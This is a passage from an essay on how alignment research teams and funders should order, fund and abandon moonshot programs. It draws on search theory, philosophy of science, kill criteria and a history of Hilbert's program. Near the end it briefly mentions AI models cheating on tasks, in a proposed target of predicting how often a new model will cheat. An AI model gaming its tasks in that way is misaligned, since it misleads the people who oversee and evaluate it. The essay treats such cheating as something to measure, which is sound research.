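| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 78% |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 40% |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it often keeps the Air Force from finishing a bad design. Building the prototypes one after another is cheapest, but on these figures it is the best plan only if a month of delay costs less than about $500,000. If each month costs $1 million, building three at once is best. If the plane is useless after month 40, building in sequence gives no better chance of having a plane in time than building a single prototype, while building three at once nearly doubles that chance.

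The US atomic bomb project had a deadline. Officials began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the most promising methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and officials canceled the planned production plant in November 1942. A project that had relied on centrifuges alone would have lost nearly a year.

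Starting projects in rounds can be better than starting them all at once, even when time matters. Scherer calculated the profit from a search in which each attempt had a 1% chance of success. Spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than making them all in one, because a success in the first round made the second unnecessary. Third and fourth rounds added little. A funder with some time could therefore start several projects, wait for the first results, and then start more if needed.

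Nelson's argument depends on prototypes that provide information cheaply. An alignment theory that can be tested early serves the same purpose. Pursuing three theories that each take eight years and can't be tested until the end may still protect the field if one of them is wrong, but it doesn't help the field decide where to put its effort in the meantime.

Researchers also learn about an approach only while somebody is working on it, so early bad luck can halt a good approach for decades. A 1954 study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living there, but it used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacterium poorly. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and few returned to it until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium.

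The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to motivate a series of simulations. Simulated researchers choose repeatedly between two methods whose success rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Each uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from the results. When everyone sees everyone's results, the group agrees quickly, but a run of bad luck can persuade all of them to drop the better method, and after that they learn nothing more about it. When each researcher sees only two neighbors' results, the group takes longer to agree but is more often right.

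Stubborn researchers had a similar effect, because they kept the unpopular method in use. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within the 10,000 rounds Zollman allowed. He concluded that diversity is valuable for a while but that a group should eventually give it up.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tested the simulations with a wider range of settings. For groups of six, the benefit of sharing less shrank to about two percentage points when the methods differed by one point, and it effectively vanished when they differed by three. The benefit was greater when researchers had less data or were fewer in number. Rosenstock and her colleagues therefore advised strongly against reducing communication, but found that the benefit of temporary diversity held up across models.

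Alignment has some features of the hard case, including weak evidence about which approach is better, but that isn't a good reason to hide results. A funder that manages projects as a portfolio, as the US energy research agency ARPA-E does, can instead pay one or two teams to keep working on an approach that has become unpopular, and review the decision on a date set in advance.

### Which approach to try first

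A small team can't try everything at once, so it needs an order. Weitzman's alpha and omega technologies were an example of a general rule, which he explained with a woman named Pandora who pays to open boxes and may keep only the best thing she finds. The rule gives each box a number z, its reservation price, defined by

cost = E[max(payoff − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the payoff exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero. So if Pandora already had something worth exactly z, she would not care whether she opened the box or stopped. She should open the boxes in order from highest z to lowest, and stop when her best find is worth more than the z of every box still closed.

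Consider two research projects, A and B.

| Project | Payoff if it works | Chance | Cost | Expected net value | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.44 |

For A, 0.5 = 0.2 × (10 − z), so z is 7.5. For B, 0.5 = 0.9 × (3 − z), so z is about 2.44. The team should start with A, although B has the higher expected net value.

As with omega, a success with A lets the team skip B. The team should try A whatever B's result, because even if B has already yielded 3, a 20% chance of gaining 7 more is worth 1.4 and A costs only 0.5. Starting with A is worth 3.26 and starting with B is worth 3.16. The difference of 0.1 comes entirely from the 20% chance that A succeeds and the team saves the 0.5 that B would cost.

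If there is time for only one project, the team should choose B, which is worth 2.2 to A's 1.5. If a deadline might prevent the second project but would leave the first result intact, the team should start with B unless it has at least an 87.5% chance of getting to the second project. A one-in-seven chance of running out of time is therefore enough to put B, the safer project, first. Weitzman expected a binding time horizon to reverse the order in this way.

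Sometimes the safer option doesn't need any research. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that the best order for opening boxes can change if the searcher may take a box without opening it. Suppose developers could adopt method B as it stands, at no further cost. The team should then spend its only project on A, because if A fails, the field can still use B, which is worth 2.7 on average.

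Weitzman also assumed that the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. When they do reveal something, he thought it would be better, other things being equal, to open the box that reveals most about the rest, though he found no simple rule for this. The ten theory teams made a poor portfolio because they shared an assumption, but an easy test of that assumption would be unusually valuable, since its result would bear on all ten.

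He allowed for another exception that describes much incremental alignment work. It may be best to start with a cheap, low-risk project that brings modest benefits while the search continues, even if that project is unlikely to be the final choice. For example, a better test for misbehavior can be useful while other people look for a theory.

A field with enough people can run A and B at the same time instead of choosing an order. That is worth 3.16, only 0.1 less than the best sequence, and it doesn't depend on having time for a second project. Running both at once is better than either order unless people are about 94% sure they will have that time.

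The team of five can't do that, but other teams may be working on the same problem. If one of them is already working on B, a second, independent attempt at B would add only 0.27 to the average result and cost 0.5. An attempt at A would cost the same and add 1.46. So the team should start with B if nobody else is working on the problem and time may be short, and with A if another team is already working on B.

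## Rules for deciding when to abandon a program

The evidence seldom settles when a team should abandon a program. A disappointing result might mean that the central idea is wrong, that an instrument was faulty, or that the team tried the idea on the wrong case. The people choosing between these explanations often have jobs that depend on the answer.

### Progressive and degenerating programs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, described a program as having a *hard core* of claims that its researchers agree not to question and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The hard core of Newtonian physics was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, a Newtonian would keep these laws and look for an unknown planet pulling it off course,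 or reconsider how the atmosphere bends light. For the team of five, the hard core might be that a few simple laws govern how every neural network learns. The belt would then include the particular equations and the simplifications behind them.

Lakatos thought that no single experiment could defeat a program, since researchers can always adjust its auxiliary assumptions. He judged a program by the results of those adjustments. A program is *progressive* while it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is *degenerating* when its researchers only explain facts after they are discovered, or when they reach new predictions only by adding unconnected assumptions.

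In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos used Edmond Halley's work as an example of a progressive program. Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return 72 years later, and it did. Lakatos's example of a degenerating program was Marxism. Marxists had boldly predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that revolution would come first to the most industrial countries, and when both predictions failed, they explained each failure. By the same standard, a theory of neural networks would be progressive if it predicted how a network would behave before anyone trained it, and degenerating if researchers had to revise its equations after every surprise.

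Lakatos set no date by which a program had to succeed. He thought that a new program might need decades before it predicted anything, and that one lagging far behind its rival could still recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit such a standard is only a "verbal ornament" with no practical force, because what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a long advance. But any limit seems arbitrary, because if it was reasonable to wait five years, it is hard to say why waiting six would not be.

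Lakatos replied that judging a program is different from telling a scientist what to do. A scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating program even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as both programs' records are public and nobody denies them. In his words, "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." People with the same evidence can therefore reasonably choose differently, as John von Neumann and David Hilbert did when Kurt Gödel's theorems challenged Hilbert's program.

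Lakatos was much less permissive about publication and funding. He thought journals should generally refuse papers from a degenerating program, and research foundations should refuse to fund it. This raises Feyerabend's question again, because a foundation has to choose a date to stop paying. Lakatos conceded that such decisions take common sense and that there should be a way to appeal them. Funders can use his criteria to decide which evidence to collect, but not how much of it justifies ending their support.

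### Working on an idea without accepting it

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, insisted on the distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it, and Kitcher's argument also depends on this distinction. People defending a struggling program tend to overlook it. They often argue that the idea might still be right, and they may be correct, but that doesn't make pursuing it the best use of the next three years.

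Laudan's rule was that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its ability to solve problems is improving faster than that of any rival. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticized the rule with the dispute over cognitive science in mind. The rule is attractive for moonshots because a young program can improve quickly even if it has solved very little. But rapid progress may only mean that researchers are solving the easy problems first. The rule also doesn't account for what the work costs or how many people are already doing it.

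In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) start from a suggestion by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that choosing a hypothesis to work on is like making an investment. On this view, researchers should weigh the knowledge they expect to gain against the time, energy and money they expect to use. A program can therefore be worth pursuing in itself and still be a worse choice than another.

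Some programs look good by this standard whatever they find. Physicists argued that they would learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. This type of argument is known as a "no-lose theorem". Few programs offer such a guarantee, and Duerr and Fischer don't think programs can usually be weighed by calculation. They ask instead that competent judges weigh qualities such as explanatory power and coherence consistently across cases. This is a useful check on special pleading. A funder that keeps one program going because "the mathematics is beautiful" should be willing to accept that reason for a rival program too.

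### The forward-looking rule

Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer has an answer once waiting costs something. Another year on a failing program is a year that the same people can't spend on anything else, and if there is a deadline they may not get it back. So a team should continue only while

(chance of success × benefit) − remaining cost > value of the best alternative use of the people

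The chance of success counts only success before the deadline, and the value of the alternative is net of its cost.

The rule does not include past spending. Suppose a program has spent 9 of its 10 units of money and has a 20% chance of a benefit worth 15. It was not worth starting, since the expected benefit is 3 and the total cost is 10. But finishing now costs only 1, for an expected net gain of 2, so the team should finish unless it could gain more than 2 elsewhere. What the money bought still matters, because a working laboratory lowers the remaining cost and trained staff may also raise the value of the alternative. Experiments on sunk costs have found that people struggle to ignore money already spent.

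A program can fail the rule without missing a target. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, had planned to award £18 million to one organization to develop machine learning for AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. Then it canceled the award. David Dalrymple, who directed the program, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities would probably arrive soon without a dedicated team. The benefit of paying for them had fallen, though the goal was as important as before.

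Dalrymple already thought he would probably choose none of the applicants. But it had not occurred to him that he could call off the competition so late until ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they just stopped. A program leader who reviews the numbers without a colleague may never consider stopping.

### How far a missed milestone should lower the estimate

The rule requires an up-to-date estimate of a program's chance of success, and milestones are the most direct way to get one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 programs, 200 are viable, meaning they would succeed if completed. Viable programs meet their first milestone 60% of the time, and the others meet it 10% of the time. Then 80 viable programs and 720 others miss it, so a program that misses has a 10% chance (80 in 800) of being viable. If all 800 attempt a second, independent milestone with the same success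 rates, 32 viable programs and 648 others miss again, so a program that misses both has a 4.7% chance of being viable.

| Results so far | Chance that the program is viable |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One miss | 10% |
| Two misses | 4.7% |
| Three misses | 2.1% |
| One success | 60% |
| A miss, then a success | 40% |

A success changes the estimated chance that a program is viable much more than a miss does, because programs that aren't viable rarely succeed and even viable ones often miss. After a miss followed by a success, the estimate is twice what it was at the start.

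To turn these figures into a decision, set the deadline aside and suppose a viable program is worth 100 units, finishing it costs 6, and the team could produce 3 elsewhere. After one miss, continuing is worth 10 − 6 = 4, slightly better than the alternative. After two misses, it is worth −1.3, so the team should not commit to finishing. If the alternative were worth 5, the team should leave after the first miss, even though the program would still be worth more than its remaining cost.

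The team could also pay for one more attempt at a milestone and then decide. After two misses, a third attempt has about a 12% chance of success, and success would bring the estimate back up to 23%. If finishing would then cost another 5 units, the third attempt is worth making if it costs less than about 1.8 units. After a third miss, a fourth attempt would be worth only 0.4 units. If each attempt costs one unit, the team should try a third time and stop if that attempt misses.

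All of this assumes the misses are independent, which they often aren't. If the same bug in the team's code caused both, the second miss provides no new evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%.

When a program has no milestones to miss, its leader may still put the chance that it is viable at 20% after five years, and nobody outside can show that this is too high. A lack of results is evidence against the program only to the extent that a viable one would have produced some by then. If a viable program had a 10% chance each year of an unmistakable success, and a nonviable one had no chance, ten years without a success would lower the estimate from 20% to only 8%. Lowering it to 4.7%, as two missed milestones could do in two years, would take more than fifteen years.

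If a program has no milestones, the funder should use the lower value from the earlier example of a moonshot without a test. The lack of milestones isn't evidence that the idea is wrong, and some theoretical work may have no natural ones.

### Kill criteria

A *kill criterion* is a result or date, fixed in advance, at which a team will stop a program. X's Project Foghorn, which tried to make fuel from seawater, had an unusually clear one. Hannun (2016) explains in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* how her team chose it. Fuel priced at the equivalent of $8 per gallon of gasoline could have competed in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. Distribution, marketing, profit and the like would take $3 of that, so the team agreed at the start to stop if it couldn't get the production cost down to $5 within five years.

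The team didn't need the five years. About half of its work went into estimating costs, with help from a chemical engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries. Greentech Media reported that the team had originally expected to make the fuel for $5 to $6 a gallon, but after two years the figure looked closer to $15. Gasoline had meanwhile fallen to about $3, so even a fuel that met the criterion would have been harder to sell, which shows how a criterion fixed in advance can become too lenient when conditions change.

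Hannun had expected to recognize easily when the project should end, but she found it hard to decide that a flaw was fatal when a breakthrough might always be close. Having chosen its number before anyone was attached to the work helped the team. Her second reason for stopping was that the fuel needed cheaper hydrogen and cheaper ways to extract carbon dioxide, and X was not the best place for that research. This reason reflects the other half of the forward-looking rule, because X had better uses for its people even though the technology might still work someday.

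Some of the team's work remained useful after the project stopped. X published the results in *The Foghorn Collection* for other inventors to use. Matt Eisaman, the scientist whose paper had inspired the project, later co-founded Ebb, which treats seawater so that it absorbs carbon dioxide from the air. Ebb's technology builds on years of research he led, according to Canary Media's *Ebb Carbon wants to pull CO2 from the sky with electricity and seawater*. Ebb has since agreed with Google to remove 3,500 tons of carbon dioxide.

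A kill criterion is only useful if it concerns the part of the program most likely to fail. X illustrates this with a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. Building the pedestal first would be pointless, but people are tempted to do it so they have something to show when the boss asks for a progress report. By the earlier calculation, meeting a milestone that 95% of viable programs and 90% of the others can meet raises a program's chance of being viable only from 20% to 21%. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, adds that money spent on the easy parts makes it harder to quit when the hard part fails. An alignment team often can't test the hard part directly, so it has to use a *proxy task*, a measurable task on which success is evidence of progress toward the real goal.

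### When the first milestone is the wrong one

Kill criteria can end good programs. In 1815, the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. According to Lakatos, Prout believed that careful measurement with the techniques of his day would confirm this, but chlorine, for example, kept coming out at about 35.5. Chemists were wrong about what counted as a pure element. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37, which nobody knew for about a century. If Prout had made whole-number measurements his kill criterion, he would have dropped an idea that was largely right.

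Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it, and an experiment by Walter Kaufmann appeared to refute Einstein's relativity soon after its publication. These cases are good evidence that a program can fail an early test and still succeed, but poor evidence of how often this happens, since historians have little reason to remember the many programs that failed an early test and deserved to end.

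Suppose there is a 30% chance that a milestone measures the wrong thing, so that viable programs do no better on it than the others. One miss then lowers the chance that the program is viable from 20% to 13%, instead of to 10%. If the team misses a second milestone with the same possible flaw, the chance falls only to 9.9%, and with the costs and benefits used earlier, finishing would still be slightly better than the alternative. But if everybody trusts the second milestone, a miss lowers the chance to 6.4%, and the team should not commit to finishing. After a doubtful miss, it is therefore better to try a different kind of test than to repeat the old one.

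Any team that misses a milestone can claim that the milestone was the wrong one. The claim is much more believable if the team wrote down its doubts about the milestone beforehand, along with the result that would settle them. Someone whose job doesn't depend on the program should help choose the milestone and judge the claim.

The number of misses to allow is a separate choice. With the original numbers, stopping after one miss ends 90% of the programs that aren't viable but also 40% of those that are. Stopping after two misses ends 81% and 16%, respectively. If the second attempt takes a year, the delay would reduce a viable program's value by about 13%, assuming the yearly deadline risk from the earlier moonshot example. That loss is modest for a program that would otherwise have been ended by mistake, but the funder also has to pay for second attempts by many programs that will never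 work.

Strict rules may also change what researchers are willing to try. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a National Academies review of the US energy research agency, cites work by the economist Gustavo Manso for the view that strict termination for failure can work well for incremental research, whereas exploration needs tolerance for failure and long time horizons. Researchers who will lose their careers if a program ends have good reason to choose safe projects or set milestones that anyone could meet. Funders can reduce this problem by keeping researchers on when they end a program.

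Besides abandoning a project, staff at ARPA-E can shrink or extend it while it is running. Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) uses the agency's internal data to show that staff make such changes often, and that they respond more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This is consistent with staff cutting the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work.

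Researchers can sometimes restart a program that they ended by mistake. Fusion researchers mostly gave up decades ago on the Z-pinch, which sends a huge current through hydrogen so that the current's own magnetic field squeezes it. But in some experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, the hydrogen stayed stable for longer than theory predicted. *Worth a Shot* (Forkin, 2025) describes how a small team at X investigated this result with faster cameras and better measuring equipment. If the hydrogen stayed stable, the rest of the engineering would be fairly simple, so the team tested stability first. After about 800 experiments, it found that instabilities began early, on a scale that the old instruments couldn't detect, and ended the project.

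In that case the original decision to give up turned out to be right, and checking it decades later took little effort. Researchers might not revisit an abandoned alignment program before the deadline. A team that stops one should therefore leave its code, failed attempts and reasons for stopping in a form that another group could pick up within weeks.

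## Hilbert's program: a refutation and what survived it

In the 1920s, the German mathematician David Hilbert set out to prove that mathematics would never contradict itself. His program was a moonshot with an unusually precise goal, and by 1928 he thought it was nearly finished. In 1930, the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems showing that its main aim could not be achieved.

### What Hilbert wanted and why it seemed urgent

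In 1902, Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. If it is, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. One such contradiction makes a whole system useless, because under the ordinary rules of logic a system that proves both a statement and its negation can prove anything, including 0 = 1.

Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory in 1908 that blocked the known paradoxes. But as Glasman (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*, both Zermelo and Hilbert thought this was not enough. There might be other, undiscovered contradictions, so they wanted a proof that there were none.

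The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer wanted a more drastic remedy. He rejected reasoning that treats an infinite collection as if someone could survey all of it. For example, he would not assert that the digits of pi either contain a run of a thousand sevens or don't without a method for finding out. Mathematicians who followed him would have had to give up many standard theorems. When Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl took Brouwer's side, Hilbert answered in the summer of 1921 with the plan now known as Hilbert's program.

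Hilbert proposed to write all of mathematics in a *formal system*, which has a fixed stock of symbols, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for getting from one line to the next. Even a proof about infinite sets is then a finite string of symbols, so the claim that no proof ends in 0 = 1 is about finite strings. He hoped to prove this claim by *finitary* methods, which use only concrete, finite objects and calculations with them. One such calculation is checking that two strokes followed by three make the same row as three followed by two. The claim that there is a prime between two given numbers is also finitary, because one can test every number between them.

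Hilbert's restriction to finitary methods was meant to persuade doubters, who would not have accepted a defense of infinite methods that used infinite methods. Kripke (2021) points out in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that these finitary methods seem to have been much narrower than those Brouwer allowed. Brouwer could hardly have rejected a proof limited to them, though he and Weyl questioned how much it would establish, since a consistent theory can still be false.

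Hilbert also wanted the formal system to be complete, meaning that it could prove or disprove every statement in its language, and he wanted a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a formula of logic is valid. In a 1927 lecture, published as *Die Grundlagen der Mathematik* (Hilbert, 1928), he said he meant to settle the foundational questions for good.

### Progress that looked better than it was

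Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* explains the simplest case of the Hilbert group's method for proving consistency. Suppose somebody has a proof of 0 = 1 that uses an infinite method only once, by referring to "a number with property A, if there is one." If we replace that phrase with 0 everywhere, every line is about particular numbers, so we can calculate whether the axioms used are true. An axiom can be false only if the proof mentions some other number, say 12, that has property A when 0 doesn't. Replacing the phrase with 12 instead makes all the axioms true. True statements about numbers don't lead to 0 = 1, so there was no such proof.

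Real proofs contain many such phrases, some inside others, and correcting one can spoil another, so one has to show that the corrections eventually end. Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann published a proof in 1924, but it contained an error. John von Neumann then gave a correct proof for a system without mathematical induction, the rule that something is true of every whole number if it is true of the first and passes from each number to the next. Ackermann devised a new version that he and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's assistant, believed covered elementary arithmetic. In 1928, Hilbert told an international congress that the proof for arithmetic was finished, and that for analysis (the theory behind calculus) only one elementary theorem about finiteness remained to be proved.

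Ackermann's new proof was also wrong. Von Neumann found a counterexample to the procedure in 1931, after Gödel's work had given everyone a strong reason to suspect a mistake. Bernays told Gödel that he had gone over the proof repeatedly and considered it correct. A funder who asked the best experts in 1928 would have heard that the program had met its hardest milestone so far, and Lakatos would probably have called it progressive. An early test is much less useful when the only people able to judge the result are hoping for success.

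### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel was trying to solve Hilbert's problems when he found that they had no solution of the kind Hilbert wanted. His notebooks, which von Plato edited in *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, indicate that he began by trying to extend a completeness theorem he had already proved. By Zach's account, he was instead trying to prove the consistency of analysis.

Gödel's first step was to turn strings of symbols into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1. Using these as exponents of successive primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. Proofs get numbers in the same way, and a long but routine calculation can check whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another. A system that contains arithmetic can therefore express facts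 about its own proofs.

The next step makes a statement refer to itself. The French logician Jacques Herbrand set it out in a letter of December 1930, which von Plato reproduces. The properties of numbers that the system can express can all be listed, as property 1, property 2 and so on. The system can express the property that a number y has when the system contains no proof that y has property y, so this property is on the list, say in place 70. Let G be the statement that 70 has property 70. By the definition of property 70, G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

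If the system proved G, it could also verify by calculation that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. A consistent system can't prove both, so it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. Under a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, the system can't disprove G either. This is the *first incompleteness theorem*. The system can confirm that any particular number does not encode a proof of G, but it can't prove this for all numbers.

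The *second incompleteness theorem* is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. It follows from the same argument, which showed that if the system is consistent, then G is true. That reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system, so if the system could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent.

Both theorems assume that a machine could check the system's proofs and that the system contains enough arithmetic to do the encoding. The second also assumes that the formula standing for "provable" has the properties provability should have. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has questioned this last assumption, and logicians have built odd definitions of provability under which a system proves a formula that might be taken to state its own consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's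 *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert would probably not have accepted these definitions.

### Which of Hilbert's aims the theorems block

| Aim | What blocks it | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Write existing mathematics in a formal system | Nothing | None |
| One system that settles every question of arithmetic | First theorem | None |
| A finitary proof that the system is consistent | Second theorem | The system can express every finitary argument |
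| Infinite methods prove no finitary statement that finitary methods can't | First theorem | General statements such as G count as finitary |
| A mechanical procedure for deciding whether any formula of logic is valid | Later work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing | Their definitions capture every mechanical procedure |

The second row applies only to proof within a single formal system. A stronger system can prove G, so Gödel did not find a question that mathematicians can never answer. The stronger system will, however, have an unprovable statement of its own.

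Most of the argument since has been over the assumption in the third row, that every finitary argument fits inside the system. If that is true, a finitary proof of consistency would be a proof inside the system, which the second theorem rules out. But Hilbert had never defined "finitary" in general and had only given examples. Gödel's 1931 paper left open whether some finitary methods lay outside the systems he had studied. In January 1931, Bernays wrote to Gödel that the program's aim was impossible if von Neumann was right that no such methods existed, but that he, like Gödel, regarded this as unsettled. By about 1934, almost everyone agreed that arithmetic could express all the methods that Hilbert's group had previously accepted.

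The fourth row comes from the logician Craig Smorynski. Hilbert sometimes wanted finitary methods to be able to prove everything that infinite methods prove about concrete numbers. But if S is a system containing only finitary mathematics, ordinary mathematics proves the statement G for S, and S does not. Detlefsen replies that Hilbert needed only a weaker guarantee, that infinite methods never contradict finitary ones. Even if he is right, the second theorem is still an obstacle to a finitary proof of this.

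### How von Neumann, Hilbert and Gentzen responded

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem on September 7, 1930, at a conference in Königsberg where von Neumann had presented Hilbert's program two days earlier. According to *Almost von Neumann, Definitely Gödel* (Formica, 2011), von Neumann was the only mathematician in the room who followed up on the announcement. The next day, Hilbert, who hadn't heard about the theorem, ended a speech to a scientific society in the same city with the words "We must know. We shall know."

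On November 20, less than three months after advocating Hilbert's program, von Neumann wrote to Gödel that he had used Gödel's methods to show that mathematics can't prove its own consistency. Gödel had already submitted the same result for publication, and von Neumann left him the credit. Von Neumann was teaching a course in Berlin on Hilbert's approach at the time. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who attended, remembered that von Neumann dropped the subject partway through and spent the rest of the course on Gödel's work.

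Von Neumann was also more certain than Gödel. Sieg's *In the Shadow of Incompleteness* quotes a note in which von Neumann explains that he has decided not to mention Gödel, because some people, including Bernays and Gödel himself, still saw hope for proof theory (the mathematical study of proofs). Von Neumann thought they were mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?*, Gödel came to agree about the program's main aim in about 1933, and later credited Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure with convincing him that his theorems were fully general.

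Hilbert continued to defend his program. In 1931 he published two papers that addressed the problems Gödel had raised but did not name him. One of them made Gödel angry, and a colleague remembered him asking something like "how can he write such a paper after what I have done?" In the preface to the first volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1934), his book with Bernays, Hilbert denied that Gödel's results had defeated his proof theory and argued that they showed only that researchers had to use the finitary standpoint more sharply.

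Bernays's preface to the same volume, by contrast, mentions a nearly complete draft of the book that he and Hilbert had to withdraw because Herbrand's and Gödel's results had completely changed the field, as Wirth (2018) notes in *A Most Interesting Draft for Hilbert and Bernays' "Grundlagen der Mathematik"*. Bernays, who prepared both volumes alone, had already changed course in practice. An outsider would have learned more about the state of the program in 1934 from the discarded draft than from Hilbert's declaration.

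Gerhard Gentzen, a young logician in Hilbert's circle, took the theorem as a guide to what a consistency proof would need. In private notes that Sieg describes, he guessed that every proof has a kind of value, and that showing a set of proofs to be consistent requires a proof of higher value. He then asked whether a proof could have a higher value and still be more certain.

In his 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent, Gentzen defined steps that turn any supposed proof of a contradiction into a simpler one, and gave each proof a measure that every step lowers. If the measure can't go down forever, the steps must end in a proof so simple that it plainly doesn't prove a contradiction.

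Gentzen could not use an ordinary whole number as the measure, because some of the steps make a proof longer. A pair of numbers is a simplified example of what he used instead. Suppose the pair starts at (2, 5), and each step either lowers the second number or lowers the first and resets the second to any value. A step from (2, 0) to (1, 1,000,000) allows many more steps, but the first number can fall only twice, so the process has to stop. Gentzen's measures nest this idea to any finite depth. Arithmetic can prove that the process stops for each fixed depth but not for all depths at once, so he had to add the principle that it stops for all of them.

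Gentzen called the principle indisputable. It involves only finite notations, and many logicians have found it convincing. But it goes beyond what Hilbert's group had accepted as finitary before 1931, and someone who seriously doubts arithmetic may doubt the principle too. Similar proofs for stronger systems need stronger principles that are harder to justify.

Von Neumann saw at once that the original aim was lost, and he was probably right to leave, given how many other problems he could work on. But he was wrong to think proof theory had no future. Hilbert was right about that, although the consistency proofs that followed did not deliver the guarantee he had promised. I think Gentzen learned the most of the three from the refutation, because he worked out exactly how much stronger the methods had to be.

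### What the program left behind

*Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) describes the program as a failure in its main aim but extremely fruitful overall. The program's most important by-product was the theory of what computers can and can't do. It grew out of Church and Turing's work on the decision problem, the search for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given formula of logic is valid. In 1936 they showed that no such procedure exists. Turing's proof used an imaginary machine that could carry out any mechanical procedure.

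Proof theory survived as a field, and Gentzen's way of writing proofs became a standard tool. He also pointed out that studying a proof can show more than the fact that its conclusion is true.

The closest thing to a partial success is *reverse mathematics*, the study of which axioms a given theorem needs, which Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed from the 1970s. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool of modern analysis, needs only a system called WKL₀, which allows some reasoning about infinite sets. If WKL₀ proves a statement of the form "for every number x there is a number y that passes a certain calculable test," so does a much weaker system that the philosopher William Tait identifies with finitary reasoning. For this part of mathematics, infinite methods are the safe convenience that Hilbert hoped for. The logician Solomon Feferman argued that most, if not all, of the mathematics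 used in science fits in systems with a comparable justification, though some of these systems reduce to ones stronger than Hilbert's finitary system.

Proof checkers such as Lean carry out the first half of Hilbert's program. A person, or by 2026 often an AI system, writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker verifies every step. This doesn't require a proof that the axioms are consistent, so Gödel's theorems don't prevent it. Lean's logic also descends from Russell's theory of types and from work in Brouwer's tradition, so Hilbert's group deserves only part of the credit.

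In hindsight, the by-products were easily worth the effort. About ten people did most of the work over ten years, many of them part-time, so it probably took less than 100 person-years. How much of the by-products would have emerged without the program is harder to judge. The editors of the English edition of *Grundlagen* think that without Hilbert's emphasis on foundations these discoveries would hardly have come when they did (MacTutor reprints their preface in *David Hilbert's 'Grundlagen der Mathematik'*). But von Plato shows that Gödel also drew on the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem, who was outside Hilbert's group, and Russell's logic was older than the program.

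In 1921, people could have counted on Hilbert's program to produce a better formal logic, because the program couldn't begin without one. They couldn't have counted on computability theory, the most valuable by-product, because it came from Hilbert being wrong. He expected a procedure to exist, which someone could show simply by producing it. Showing that none exists requires a definition of what every possible procedure could do, and Hilbert had little reason to think that anyone would need one.

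The program is also famous partly because its by-products were so good, which means we can't infer from it how often an ambitious failure was worth funding. A funder can reasonably give a moonshot credit for tools it will have to build, but should give much less credit for discoveries that nobody can name yet.

### What alignment can take from the case

Gödel could refute the program because Hilbert had been so specific. If Hilbert had asked only for "secure foundations," his supporters could have gone on claiming progress indefinitely. The one important term he left vague was "finitary," and he used that vagueness to defend the program in 1934. Before starting, an alignment team could look for a similarly vague term in its own goal. For the team of five, it is probably "explains" in "a theory that explains any model." The team might agree that its theory fails unless it can predict, to within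 five percentage points, how often a new model will cheat on a given set of tasks, using only the training data and settings.

It may also be worth paying somebody to look for a proof that the goal is impossible. Gödel seems to have found his refutation in only a few months, from about May to September 1930, and Kripke shows that a similar result arises naturally from Hilbert's own approach to consistency proofs. The refutation might therefore have come sooner if someone in Hilbert's group had looked for it.

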